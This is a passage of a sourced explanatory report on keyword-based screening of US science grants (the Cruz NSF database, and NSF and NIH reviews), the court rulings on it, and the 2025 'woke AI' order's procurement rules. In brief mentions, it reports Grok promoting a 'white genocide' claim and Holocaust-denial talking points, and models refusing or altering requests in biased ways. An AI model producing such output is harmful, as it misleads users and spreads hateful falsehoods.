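The first step removed very few grants, since about 90 percent of all NSF grants contained at least one keyword and 80 percent contained two or more. The keywords included everyday words such as "historically", "institutional", "political" and "status". They also included "ally", which would match "typically" and "especially" if the program searched for strings of letters instead of whole words.

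The Excel formula removed the most grants. If a description had "bias" in one sentence and "cultural" in another, the program tagged both words, but the formula counted them only if the phrase "cultural bias" appeared. This was sensible, though the staff did not publish the formula.

Hicks, who does similar text searches professionally, was puzzled that the staff's second removal of grants with a single keyword cut 5,715 grants. The first pass had already removed all such grants, so the second should have changed nothing. Hicks suspected either bad reporting or a serious error in the code. A more innocent explanation is that the formula, applied between the two passes, may have canceled some of the tags, leaving many grants with one keyword instead of two.

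The list still contained research on subjects such as the diversity of black holes, so the staff searched for words with several meanings, such as "barrier" and "black", and, in their words, removed grants "without true scientific purpose". They presumably meant that they removed the grants that did have a scientific purpose. They did not explain how they decided which grants to remove.

Finally, the staff individually reviewed 1,461 grants, including every grant over $1 million. These 1,461 made up 42 percent of the grants and 62 percent of the money, so the common complaint that nobody checked the list is only partly fair. The review removed 31 grants, or 2 percent of those reviewed.

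The House Science Committee Democrats estimated that more than 70 grants wouldn't belong on the list even by Cruz's standards if mistakes were as common among the unreviewed grants as among the reviewed ones. The correct estimate is about 44, because there were only 2,053 unreviewed grants. But neither number is a good measure of the list's accuracy, because the same people chose the keywords and did the review, and they left in many grants that other readers considered ordinary science.

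The most common keywords help explain why. In the report, "underrepresented" and its variants have a frequency of 2,716, and "equity" and "equitable" have 2,550, but "social justice" has only 102. The law's seventh broader-impact goal contains two of the keywords, "women" and "underrepresented", so an applicant who copied it out would have used enough to get past the rule about single keywords.

The staff acknowledged that Congress sometimes tells NSF to reach communities with fewer resources, such as rural areas, but argued that the flagged grants went beyond this. According to the Democrats, the staff never mentioned the broader impacts criterion.

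### How AI research got onto the list

The staff were not searching for AI research. Their keywords do not include "fairness", "misinformation", "AI safety" or "algorithm", or even "bias" on its own. But several of the keywords have technical meanings that are common in computing and engineering:

- *Biases* are some of the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern AI.
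- To *discriminate* is to tell categories apart, such as tumors and healthy tissue.
- *Polarization* is the direction in which a light wave vibrates.
- A *barrier* can be a mathematical boundary that engineers use to prove that a robot will never enter a dangerous state.
- A *privileged* account on a computer has powers that ordinary users lack.

The House Democrats quote the description of one flagged image recognition project: neural networks are "strongly biased towards seeing image textures rather than geometric shapes". The software may identify a cat by its fur and ignore its outline, a robustness problem unrelated to race or sex. The keyword list has separate entries for "biased", "biased toward" and "biased towards", so this one phrase may have counted as several keywords.

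The three fields differed in how likely their grants were to be flagged. A fairness project like the call-center study would almost certainly use several keywords, such as "biases", "underrepresented" and "equitable". Misinformation researchers often write about "political" attitudes, "polarization" or "hate speech", which are all on the list. A project on hidden faults in language models might use none of the keywords, unless the researchers added something about outreach.

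The House Democrats calculated that flagged grants worth $217 million, about a tenth of the money in the database, mentioned "artificial intelligence". They got this number from a keyword search too, so it can include projects that mention AI only in passing. It can also include projects that the Senate staff meant to flag, such as a $5 million effort to promote "gendered racial equity in artificial intelligence education". The Democrats also found that divisions in NSF's computer science directorate made 422 of the flagged awards, worth about $240 million, though much of computer science isn't AI.

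The largest grant in the database gave more than $29 million to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which supplies computing power for AI research. Its director, William Gropp, told Carr and Manto that he didn't know exactly why it was on the list, "because we're an AI resource for the nation". He suspected it was flagged because the project aimed to serve minority-serving institutions and states that have historically received less research money, many of them Republican-leaning.

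The proposal also blamed a lack of diversity for "embedded biases and other systemic inequalities found in AI systems today". That passage uses three keywords, "biases", "systemic" and "inequalities", in the sense the staff had in mind. The grant was also large enough for individual review, so the staff presumably read the proposal and decided to keep it on the list. They were right that it made a contestable claim about fairness, but most people would describe the $29 million grant as funding for computing power.

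The list also included work on making self-driving vehicles safer, according to Michigan Public's *Sen. Ted Cruz's list of 'woke' science includes self-driving cars* (2025). Joshua Weitz, a biologist quoted in the story, thought many projects unrelated to DEI were flagged because they promised to involve more women and underrepresented groups in science.

### Three audits of the database

After Cruz released the database, people with very different politics said it was full of mistakes. *‘Sloppy’: Some scholars say the list includes grants that aren’t DEI*, published by the conservative outlet The College Fix, quoted an anthropologist whose student had received a grant to test theories of how culture spreads. Three groups audited the list, each in a different way.

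Only the blogger Scott Alexander estimated an error rate. For his Astral Codex Ten post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*, he read the abstracts of 100 randomly chosen grants and judged 40 to be woke, 20 borderline and 40 not woke. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about 10 percentage points, so if he had read the whole database, he would probably have called between 30 and 50 percent of it woke, or roughly 1,000 to 1,700 grants.

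That margin covers only sampling error, not errors in Alexander's judgment. He classified the abstracts alone, without written criteria, in an hour, or 36 seconds per abstract. Some of his classifications could easily have gone the other way. For instance, he counted as woke a scholarship program for low-income science students at four Montana colleges, two of them tribal, because of its language about identity and marginalized communities. He thought that about half of the woke grants were roughly similar career programs, which he considered overdone but not propaganda. He considered only 10 to 20 percent of the database foolish in the way Cruz meant.

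Alexander also estimated that woke grants made up 2 to 3 percent of all Biden-era science. By the committee's totals, the share should be a little over 4 percent of NSF grants, since the database contains about 11 percent of NSF grants and he judged 40 percent of the grants in the database to be woke.

To look for mistakes, ProPublica's reporters had one of the models behind ChatGPT go through all the descriptions as if it were an investigative journalist hunting for Marxist propaganda, woke ideology or DEI. They focused on the grants where it found none, and read the full summaries of those and many others themselves.

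One flagged grant was for a $470,000 study of how mint plants evolved and spread, apparently because the application used "diversify" about plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team. Another project, on sensors for infectious diseases, used "POC" to mean "point of care", but the staff's keyword list has it as an abbreviation for "people of color". These are convincing examples of errors, but they don't show how common errors were, because ProPublica was looking for them and didn't give a percentage.

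House Science Committee Democrats (2025) mostly criticized the method. They sent their staff's report to NSF's director that April, with a letter that called Cruz's main finding "demonstrably false". The staff found that 14 percent of the descriptions in the database were duplicates. NSF often gives each university in a joint project a separate award with the same description, so the duplicates don't mean that Cruz's staff counted any money twice. But the database contains closer to 3,000 projects than 3,483.

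The Democrats also found that only 26 percent of the awards came from the divisions that make most of NSF's grants for widening participation in science. They took this as a sign that most of the flagged grants had some other main purpose. That is probably right, but the division is only a rough guide to a grant's purpose, because the other 74 percent includes social science grants, some of which are about race or gender.

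The Democrats' report also has flaws. They say in several headings that the Cruz report "demands" the cancellation of grants, but the recommendations in the Cruz report's conclusion are to cut off federal money to certain universities and end NSF policies that came out of the 2021 memo and the 2022 task force. The Democrats also suggest that the word "Hispanic" was enough to flag a grant at a university that is legally a Hispanic-Serving Institution. The published list includes phrases such as "Hispanic communities", but not "Hispanic" alone or "Hispanic-serving".

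Despite these problems, the three audits agree that a large part of the database is ordinary science. By Alexander's count, the best available, clear mistakes were as common as clear hits. None of the audits checked the grants that Cruz's staff had removed, so nobody knows how many real DEI projects the list missed. Moore thought it missed very few, but the second single-keyword step removed thousands of grants, which could include social justice projects that used only one of the keywords.

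### The extra sentence

Alexander also worked out where most of the mistakes came from. One grant in his sample funded research on devices that run on energy collected from their surroundings, such as radio waves. Attackers can exploit worn-out capacitors to make these devices malfunction, and the researchers wanted to find defenses. The abstract is entirely technical until the last sentence, where the researchers say the project will also "promote equitable outcomes for women in computer science" through school outreach. The committee's keywords included both "equitable" and "women."

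Alexander found a sentence about outreach, student hiring or possible beneficiaries in about 90 percent of the grants that he judged not woke, and in most of the borderline ones. If his sample is representative, at least a third of the grants in the database, and perhaps half, are there because of one such sentence.

Words with a double meaning explain many of the funniest examples but far fewer of the mistakes. One of those examples, a study of beetle horns, was more likely flagged for "diversified", which described the horns, and "promote diversity", which described what genes do, than for the genetic term "cis-regulatory", which Alexander thought was part of the reason. "Cis" isn't a keyword by itself.

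He guessed that researchers had added the outreach sentence because someone told them the Biden administration's NSF would mark them down without it. His point about incentives is well supported. Tammie Visintainer, a professor of science education whom Cruz's staff singled out, told Michigan Public that applicants need to address participation "in order to be competitive", though she also believes they should. Moore, who is on the other side of the debate, called this part of a proposal "an exercise in fiction writing".

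The part about Biden is less convincing, because the pressure began before he took office. Moore had stopped reviewing for NSF around 2013 over the broader impacts requirement. ProPublica found a flood-control project in Houston that may have been flagged for "socioeconomic" and "equal opportunity", words in a standard passage that NSF had written during Trump's first term. More than two dozen other grants in the database contained the same passage. The Biden administration may have made such language more common, but scientists had been writing it for years under presidents of both parties.

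Some grants made outreach promises specific enough to check. A Villanova University study of concussions, for example, promised activities for a Girl Scouts day and a high school academy for underrepresented minorities. Other promises were so vague that nobody could have said whether the researchers kept them. An abstract seldom shows how much of the budget went to outreach, but the staff counted the full value of every flagged grant toward the $2.05 billion. The amount NSF spent on DEI through these grants must be much smaller, though no one has calculated it.

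These sentences were an early form of relabeling, and later officials took them at face value. The practice supports a Republican complaint, because encouraging chemists and engineers to make token promises about diversity wastes their time and invites cynicism. It also makes the database less reliable, since a token promise is poor evidence that a project is ideological.

Cruz seemed to accept the distinction between grants that were about diversity and grants that merely mentioned it. When Carr and Manto asked him about grants with only a small diversity component, he said that a project should continue if that component "can reasonably be severed" and the rest has merit. By that standard, the work on energy-harvesting devices should continue without the last sentence of its abstract. But his staff had not separated the two kinds of grants. That would have required reading all the abstracts,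 which Astral Codex Ten estimated would take 34 hours.

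## How did lists of words enter federal funding decisions?

On January 20 and 21, 2025, his first two days back in office, President Trump signed four executive orders that limited what federal grants could support. One required agencies to end "equity-related" grants as far as the law allowed, and another barred them from spending federal money to promote "gender ideology". A third required grant recipients to certify that they ran no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. The fourth, on free speech, barred officials from using federal money to unconstitutionally restrict Americans' speech.

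On January 27, OMB told every agency to check its funding programs for conflicts with the orders. The next day, NSF told researchers that it was pausing review panels, new awards and payments while it checked. Agencies had to find the affected grants among thousands of others, and a word search was the quickest way to start, but none of the orders told grant officers which words to look for.

Federal judges soon blocked the freeze, and NSF resumed payments on February 2. According to the Association of American Universities, NSF said it was no longer stopping payments solely because a grant might conflict with the orders. NSF continued to review the grants.

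### NSF's review of 10,000 grants

NSF managers selected about 10,000 active grants that contained at least one of several dozen keywords. The keywords included "women", "trauma", "barriers", "historically" and "institutional", as Johnson, Dance and Achenbach reported in *Here are the words putting science in the crosshairs of Trump's orders*. Darby Saxbe, a professor at the University of Southern California, published the list of keywords. The list came with a decision chart for the reviewing staff, and Futurism's *Black List* reproduced the chart.

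Six NSF employees described the process to reporters from Nature, whose story appears in Scientific American's *Inside the NSF's Effort to Scour Research Grants*. Their account and the internal document that Johnson and colleagues saw suggest that a grant went through roughly these steps:

1. A search found a keyword in the grant.
2. Two staff members, working separately, checked how the researchers had used the word.
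3. If the use had nothing to do with the orders, the staff cleared the grant and wrote a justification.
4. If it did, they flagged the grant for "further action", which could mean modifying it, archiving it, or canceling some or all of it.
5. A team of five to eight employees checked any revised grant and sent it to the Office of the Director for approval.

Staff had to finish their readings by 5 p.m. on February 3, and the deadline for acting on the flagged grants was February 7. The criteria for flagging a grant covered foreign aid, climate science and domestic energy as well as diversity.

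NSF's review was more careful than the Senate staff's search because it checked the context in which words appeared, whereas nobody individually read most of the grants flagged in the Senate search. NSF told its staff to flag "accessibility" if it was about diversity but not if it was about access to data. Managers later explained by email that the orders covered individuals' socioeconomic status but not rural communities, which counted as geographic diversity.

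Under these rules, staff should have cleared a grant that mentioned the "biases" inside a neural network. But NSF had people from a different field review each grant to avoid conflicts of interest, and a geologist might not know that "biases" can be a technical term. Even a computer scientist would have found the call-center study harder to clear, because it really is about how software treats different groups of people.

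It isn't clear how many grants the staff flagged. The MuckRock public records request *Documentation of keyword-based vetting process of active awards* puts the number left after the first stage at about 1,200, but NSF has not confirmed this. If the figure is right, the first stage eliminated almost nine out of ten of the selected grants, which would mean the keywords alone were a very poor guide.

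The House Science Committee Democrats found that every NSF keyword matched one in the Cruz report. This fits what NSF later told a court about its search terms. *What is Happening at NSF?* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, lists "bias" among NSF's keywords, which seems to conflict with the finding because the Cruz report has no entry for "bias" alone. But Johnson and colleagues give the NSF keyword as "biases", which the Cruz report does include.

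NSF spokesperson Michelle Negrón told the Daily Trojan that the agency was reviewing its work "to be compliant with the existing executive orders" (*NSF flags DEI-related terms in research projects*). An agency can't ignore a presidential order, and with this many grants NSF needed some way to decide which to read first. Some staff objected that Congress requires NSF to widen participation in science, and that a president can't cancel a law by executive order. One employee called the orders illegal, while another thought NSF was "doing an honest job, as painful as it can be".

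### What NSF told applicants

On March 14, 2025, NSF updated its website to tell applicants not to avoid particular keywords in order to comply with the orders. The House Democrats said this guidance was conflicting and endangered proposals, since NSF had just finished searching for those same words.

NSF could reasonably advise applicants to change a program rather than its vocabulary, since deleting the word "women" from a proposal for a women-only program doesn't change who can join. But applicants had seen the list of words, and nobody could promise them that a reader would judge the program and not the wording.

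On April 18, NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, published a statement of priorities. It said that projects whose impact is limited to subgroups of people defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, "do not effectuate NSF priorities". In the accompanying questions and answers, NSF allows researchers to study or recruit people based on such characteristics if doing so is intrinsic to the research question, the project isn't about widening participation in science, and the work fills an important gap in knowledge. In NSF's example, researchers developing technology for people with disabilities may need to test it on them.

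Fairness research could be funded or rejected under this policy. Comparing dialects is intrinsic to the call-center study's question, and emergency services need the answer. But a program officer could decide that a project to help speakers of a few dialects has too narrow an impact, particularly if most of those speakers belong to one ethnic group.

NSF was much blunter about misinformation. Citing the January order on free speech, it wrote that it "will not support research with the goal of combating" misinformation, disinformation or "malinformation" that could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights in a way that "advances a preferred narrative". The qualifications might leave room for a study of how rumors spread, if the researchers don't aim to stop them. But elsewhere on the page, NSF lists misinformation without qualification as a subject of grants it had ended. The page doesn't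 mention AI safety, and it names AI as one of the administration's priorities.

When asked whether there were words to avoid, NSF answered, "There is not a list of words." It also said it was returning proposals that didn't fit its priorities, sometimes after outside experts had reviewed them.

NSF began canceling grants on the day of the statement and had ended more than 400 by April 21, according to a New York Times story in The Spokesman-Review. Casey Fiesler, a researcher who lost a grant, suspected that the word "misinformation" in her abstract was the reason. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, ended roughly 2,200 grants that year, CIDRAP News reported in *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*.

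### Political appointees get the final say

In August 2025, Trump signed an order called "Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking". It requires political appointees, or people they designate, to review and approve new grants, renewals and withdrawals of funds, according to APS News' *Trump gives political appointees final say on grants* (2025). The reviewers must also make sure awards match the president's priorities, including his policies on race and gender. In the preamble, Trump cited an unnamed study for the claim that more than a quarter of new NSF grants had gone to DEI and other left-wing causes. The claim almost certainly refers to the Senate staff's figure of 27 percent.

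The best argument for the order is that taxpayers can vote out a president whose appointees spend money badly, but not a panel of professors, who may share the assumptions of the colleagues they are judging. NSF's outside reviewers had only ever given advice, so the order didn't take any formal power from them. It transferred the power to overrule them from career scientists to people the president chose.

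The order also made it harder to tell whether a proposal's wording affects its chances. An appointee can reject a project without a keyword list, but one with hundreds of grants to approve will probably read little more than the title and abstract. Scientific American's *Trump Order Gives Political Appointees Vast Powers over Research Grants* reported that researchers feared for the long tradition of peer review.

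NSF staff told APS News that political review had begun at the agency before the order. NOTUS's *'Graveyard for Grants'* reports that in 2026 the new reviews at NIH stalled hundreds of awards that senior leaders had approved, including awards for research on maternal health, contraceptives and drug abuse.

The White House's plan to extend appointees' approval of grants to the whole government drew almost half a million responses, Roll Call reported in *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). It was still a proposal when the Congressional Research Service updated *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026) on September 4, and Congress has since paused work on the plan.

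In December 2025, NSF lowered the minimum number of reviews, which also gave people inside the agency more influence. The staff memo announcing the change shows no sign of a political motive. In it, NSF told program officers to make full use of automated tools, especially those that identify proposals to return without review. The memo referred them to NSF's published grounds for returning a proposal and didn't mention searching for political words.

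### NIH's text-analysis tool

NIH has gone further than NSF and made a word search a routine part of funding. NIH's *Staff Guidance* (2025), dated December 12, tells staff to scan every application they plan to fund and every ongoing project for terms "that may potentially be associated with misalignment" with the agency's priorities. Only grants involved in lawsuits are exempt. If the scan finds nothing, the award can go ahead. If it finds something, a staff member must read the grant and either document that it fits the priorities or renegotiate it with the researcher's institution. If they can't agree on changes, NIH can decline to make a new award or, with the approval of its director, Jay Bhattacharya, end an existing one.

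After a renegotiation, officials scan the grant again. A central team marks it yellow if it needs more changes and red if it probably cannot be fixed, and NIH holds the money until someone resolves the problem.

Officials insist in the guidance that staff are "not just 'changing words'" and that "in most cases" some of the underlying work must change too. NIH's *NOT-OD-26-007* reminded researchers that the revised aims, title and abstract become binding conditions of the award. A researcher who agrees to a new description but carries out the old plan can lose the grant.

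In practice, the changes range from trivial word substitutions to serious narrowing of the research. In Government Executive's *'Highly problematic for a thousand reasons'* (2026), an NIH program director said that a researcher who had written "diverse perspectives" might have to write "various perspectives" unless staff justified the original. NIH also told staff that a project framed around "health equity" might instead study a specific health disparity, and that interventions on poverty, employment or immigration generally fall outside its priorities. A team that had planned to test whether help with rent reduces asthma attacks might therefore have to drop that part of the study.

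NIH's scientific argument is strongest for terms such as "health equity". People use the phrase to mean different things, so researchers have to choose something more specific to measure, such as the difference in death rates between two groups. The guidance also explicitly allows research on health disparities and on particular racial groups when there is a scientific reason for it. Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for NIH's parent department, told NOTUS that the tool was meant to uphold "gold-standard scientific rigor" (*NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'*), but "various perspectives" is no more rigorous than "diverse perspectives".

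The tool is also imprecise. It searches for about 235 terms and flags as many as half of grants, including some on cancer, diabetes and heart disease, according to New York Times reporting that Agarwal summarizes in *New Reporting Shows NIH Grantmaking Slowdown Is Shrinking American Science*. The Times named the tool as one cause of a sharp slowdown in new awards, along with the shutdown, staff losses and political review, but nobody has measured how much of the delay the tool caused.

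NIH has a secret list of terms that delay grants and sometimes force a rewrite. Bhattacharya wrote in August 2025 that there was no list of "banned words", which is true in the sense that a flagged term doesn't automatically block a grant, because staff can defend it. But for a researcher who needs to pay a lab technician next month, a delay may be little better than a ban. The guidance also bans at least one kind of term outright. It says that terms such as "LatinX", which don't match the government's standard ethnic categories, "should not be used" for groups in a study.

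Most NIH staff have never seen the full list. They learn which words the tool found in a particular grant, and some have pooled what they know. In the R&D World article *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*, Jenna Norton, an NIH employee and critic of the policy, said the tool flagged "African American" and "Hispanic American" for a time in 2025. Officials later removed those terms and added others, including "policy".

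NIH hasn't publicly said why it keeps the 235 terms secret, but it might be to stop researchers from removing them and changing nothing else, which is the superficial rewording NIH says it doesn't want. Without the list, though, people will avoid far more words than they need to. For this reason, 27 UNIHTED's *Discriminatory policies at NIH are worsening disparities* (2026), written by current and former NIH staff, advises researchers not to censor their applications in advance.

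Some outside experts saw the guidance as an improvement that would turn future terminations into "more of a dialogue that researchers can push back on", according to an Inside Higher Ed article that colleges4us (2025) reposted. That is probably right compared with the form letters of early 2025.

### Bans, triggers and rumors

People often use "banned words" for three different things: a written rule against a term or subject, a search that flags a grant for closer review, and a guess about why an application failed. The best-known list, which The New York Times compiled in March 2025, combined words from memos, guidance and other documents across the government, so a word on it could have come from an agency's rules for its own website and have nothing to do with grants.

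| Word or subject | Where it mattered | What kind of restriction was it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Pregnant people", "transgender" and about 20 other terms | The CDC's own website | Written guidance on what to edit or remove |
| "LatinX" | Descriptions of study groups in NIH grants | Written ban |
| Combating misinformation | NSF grants | Written ban on a research goal, with qualifications |
| "Women", "barriers", "biases" | Existing NSF grants in early 2025 | Review trigger |
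| "Health equity", "gender" | NIH grants since late 2025 | Review trigger |
| "Biodiversity" | Advice from at least one university | Rumor about automated screening |

The advice about "biodiversity" comes from E&E News' *Trump takes 'giant wrecking ball' to US research*, which reported that a university feared AI-based grant review. The fear had some basis, since the Cruz database contained biodiversity research, but nobody had shown that an agency was using AI to review grants.

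### The returned fellowship applications

A more difficult case arose after NSF invited applications in September 2025 for its Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate study. The eligible fields included life sciences, chemistry and psychology, but NSF returned at least dozens of applications in those fields without review, telling the students that their research didn't meet the eligibility requirements. Some of the students had chosen their field from NSF's own menu.

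According to Eos, one of the returned applications was about photosynthesis in bromeliads, the plant family that includes pineapples. The student's adviser, Karolina Heyduk, said it was clearly within the eligible fields and had nothing to do with agriculture, health or policy. Some students appealed, and NSF replied that it had "thoroughly screened" their applications and would not reconsider them.

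On Reddit, applicants wondered whether a filter had caught particular words. One had used "underrepresented" in a personal statement to describe an earlier program. Others suspected the word "ethanol" in studies of rats, and a student who worked on bears worried about "black".

Nobody has shown that NSF used a word filter on these applications. The students' suspicion was reasonable because they knew NSF had searched grants for words before, but the evidence consists of suspicious words that applicants found in their own rejected applications. Almost any application contains a word from one of the published lists. To test the idea, someone would have to check whether applications with those words were returned more often than similar ones without them, or find the screening instructions. A strict or careless reading of the eligibility rules could also explain the rejections, particularly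 in fields close to medicine, but it is hard to see how it would explain the rejection of the bromeliad application.

### What the courts have decided

Judges have ruled mostly on canceled grants, and only indirectly on the word lists. In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled against NIH's terminations. 27 UNIHTED quotes him calling the process an "effort to rubber stamp an ideological purge". That August the Supreme Court left in place his decision against the NIH guidance behind the terminations, but let NIH stop paying for the grants while the case continued. Feldesman's *Ninth Circuit Orders Reinstatement of Federal Research Grants*, a law firm's analysis, explains that as a result, researchers who want money under a grant agreement must go to the Court of Federal Claims, a specialized court in Washington.

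University of California researchers had more success with a free speech argument. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered agencies including NSF to restore two groups of grants. The agencies had cut one group because of what the judge called "blacklisted" DEI topics, and the other through form letters that did not explain the decision.

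On May 26, 2026, the Ninth Circuit in *Thakur v. Trump* (2026) upheld the order for the DEI grants and reversed it for the form letters. The court held that the agencies had aimed to suppress viewpoints the government disagreed with, which probably violates the First Amendment. The decision is preliminary and covers only University of California researchers, whose lawyers asked for a final judgment in July. 27 UNIHTED (2026) reports that filings in the case confirm that NIH used an internal search tool to flag the university's grants by the terms they contained.

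Other judges have reached different results. In 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon called the cancellation of humanities grants over DEI "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination", according to PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. But another district court let NSF go ahead with canceling more than 1,700 grants, according to a summary in Feedbagel's *Ninth Circuit upholds block on Trump administration's termination of UC research grants*.

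These cases help researchers whose grants were terminated. People applying for new grants are in a weaker position, because the government has more freedom in awarding grants than in terminating them, and rejected applicants seldom have a document that gives the real reason. The California researchers could show a judge the termination letters and the agencies' lists of forbidden topics, whereas the fellowship applicants have an email about eligibility.

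## What does the 2025 order against "woke AI" require, and does it reach research?

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it meets two requirements called the *Unbiased AI Principles*. The order governs purchases and doesn't mention research grants, though it could affect research indirectly.

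### The problem and the two principles

Trump argues in the order that Americans will rely on AI to learn and find information, and that "ideological biases or social agendas" built into a model distort its answers. He calls DEI one of the most destructive of these ideologies. By his definition, DEI in AI includes:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how races or sexes are represented in a model's output
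- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

He gives three examples. An image model, evidently Google's Gemini, changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Another model refused to make pictures celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first two examples are about pictures, although the order defines an LLM as a model that produces "natural-language responses".

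The definition could both help and hinder fairness researchers, who measure discrimination by race or sex. A chatbot that gave women worse career advice would fail their audits and arguably violate the order too. But a developer who corrected an image tool that drew every doctor as a man might, under the definition, be manipulating how the sexes are represented.

The item about concepts is the hardest to apply. A personnel officer who wants a summary of research on unconscious bias needs a model that can use the concept. Trump presumably meant that a model shouldn't treat such concepts as settled fact, but he didn't write that distinction into the order.

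The first principle, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully. The model must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that doesn't manipulate its answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A speechwriter can therefore still get a speech in favor of gun control by asking for one.

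The order also lets vendors meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing a model's test results, specifications or *system prompt* (the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything). On its own, this provision would let a company sell an opinionated model as long as it disclosed the opinions. The demand for a neutral tool seems to rule that out, and the order doesn't explain how to reconcile the two requirements.

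Agencies must write the principles into every new LLM contract and, where practicable, into existing ones. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for taking the system out of service.

### What vendors must hand over

Trump gave OMB 120 days to write detailed guidance and told it to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), on December 11, three weeks late. In the memo, he requires agencies to request at least the following from anyone who wants to sell them an LLM:

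1. an acceptable use policy, which explains what the developer does and doesn't allow
2. a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as the training process, known risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox

This isn't much to ask, since large developers generally publish most of it already. An agency can request more when the planned use calls for it, as with a chatbot for the public. It might ask for the system prompt, a description of the content filters, any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's rules, and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of such a test.

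He also limited what agencies should ask of vendors. Where practicable, agencies should not force a vendor to reveal sensitive technical data such as *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. They should consider that a reseller knows less about a model than its developer does. Neutrality will also matter less for some tools, such as one that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and military operations, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. Agencies also don't have to apply it to free open-source models, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. All agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. The memo expires in December 2027 unless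 OMB extends it.

*In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance "relatively limited" because it bans no particular model and only requires information. That is accurate about the paperwork but slightly understates the guidance overall, because Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor who refuses to correct a violation.

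### How agencies wrote it into contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, took three drafts to write a contract clause. The first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), copied most of the order's principles. The June draft listed ways ideology might enter a model, such as through the choice of training data, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. That draft also let the government test models without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless it took action against a contractor for bias.

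Companies objected to both drafts. A trade coalition whose members often sell models that other companies built told GSA that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (quoted in Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

GSA conceded much of this. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the final clause, Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

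The Energy Department had meanwhile written its own, stricter clause in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May 8 letter to its contracting officers.

| Document | Rule on ideology | Contractor's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Agencies may buy only models developed under the principles |
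| OMB memo, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" | Contracts must address compliance |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Names DEI, and omits the exception for judgments the user requests or can see | "Commercial efforts" |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | No favoring or disfavoring of any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | "Will ensure" neutral default answers |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | No explicit ban on ideological judgments | "Reasonable efforts" toward factual, objective answers |

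GSA's final clause still lets the government suspend a model at any time and run its own tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor's share of decommissioning costs can't exceed 25 percent of the affected order.

The Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the official in charge told purchasing staff that they must comply with the White House's directives but can adapt the wording to the risks of each purchase.

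Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". The administration had not imposed any by late March 2026, according to *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026).

Hickok's main example is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Her organization and others warned OMB that Grok had promoted the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust deniers' talking points. The government nevertheless kept expanding its use of Grok. The version it buys might behave differently from the public one, but outsiders can't check because they can't see the government's test results. xAI also signed its 18-month contract in September 2025, before the memo, and agencies have to revise such contracts early only "to the extent practicable".

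If the administration applied the order evenly, it would at least have to examine the complaint about Grok. So far, the order has led to many contract terms but no publicly known penalty.

### Purchases, not grants

A professor with an NSF grant can train a language model to argue for one party without violating the order, because no agency is buying the model. If her university sold a chatbot to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the university would be a vendor and the rules would apply. The order doesn't cover the call-center study either. If an agency bought the finished software, it would still have to decide whether the principles should apply, since speech recognition software isn't necessarily an LLM.

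The order's reach is less clear for government laboratories. Vought expects agencies that develop their own language models to document how they built in the principles. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories under "management and operating" contracts. The department left these contracts out of its letter, citing the "complexities" of applying the policy to basic and applied research, and promised further guidance.

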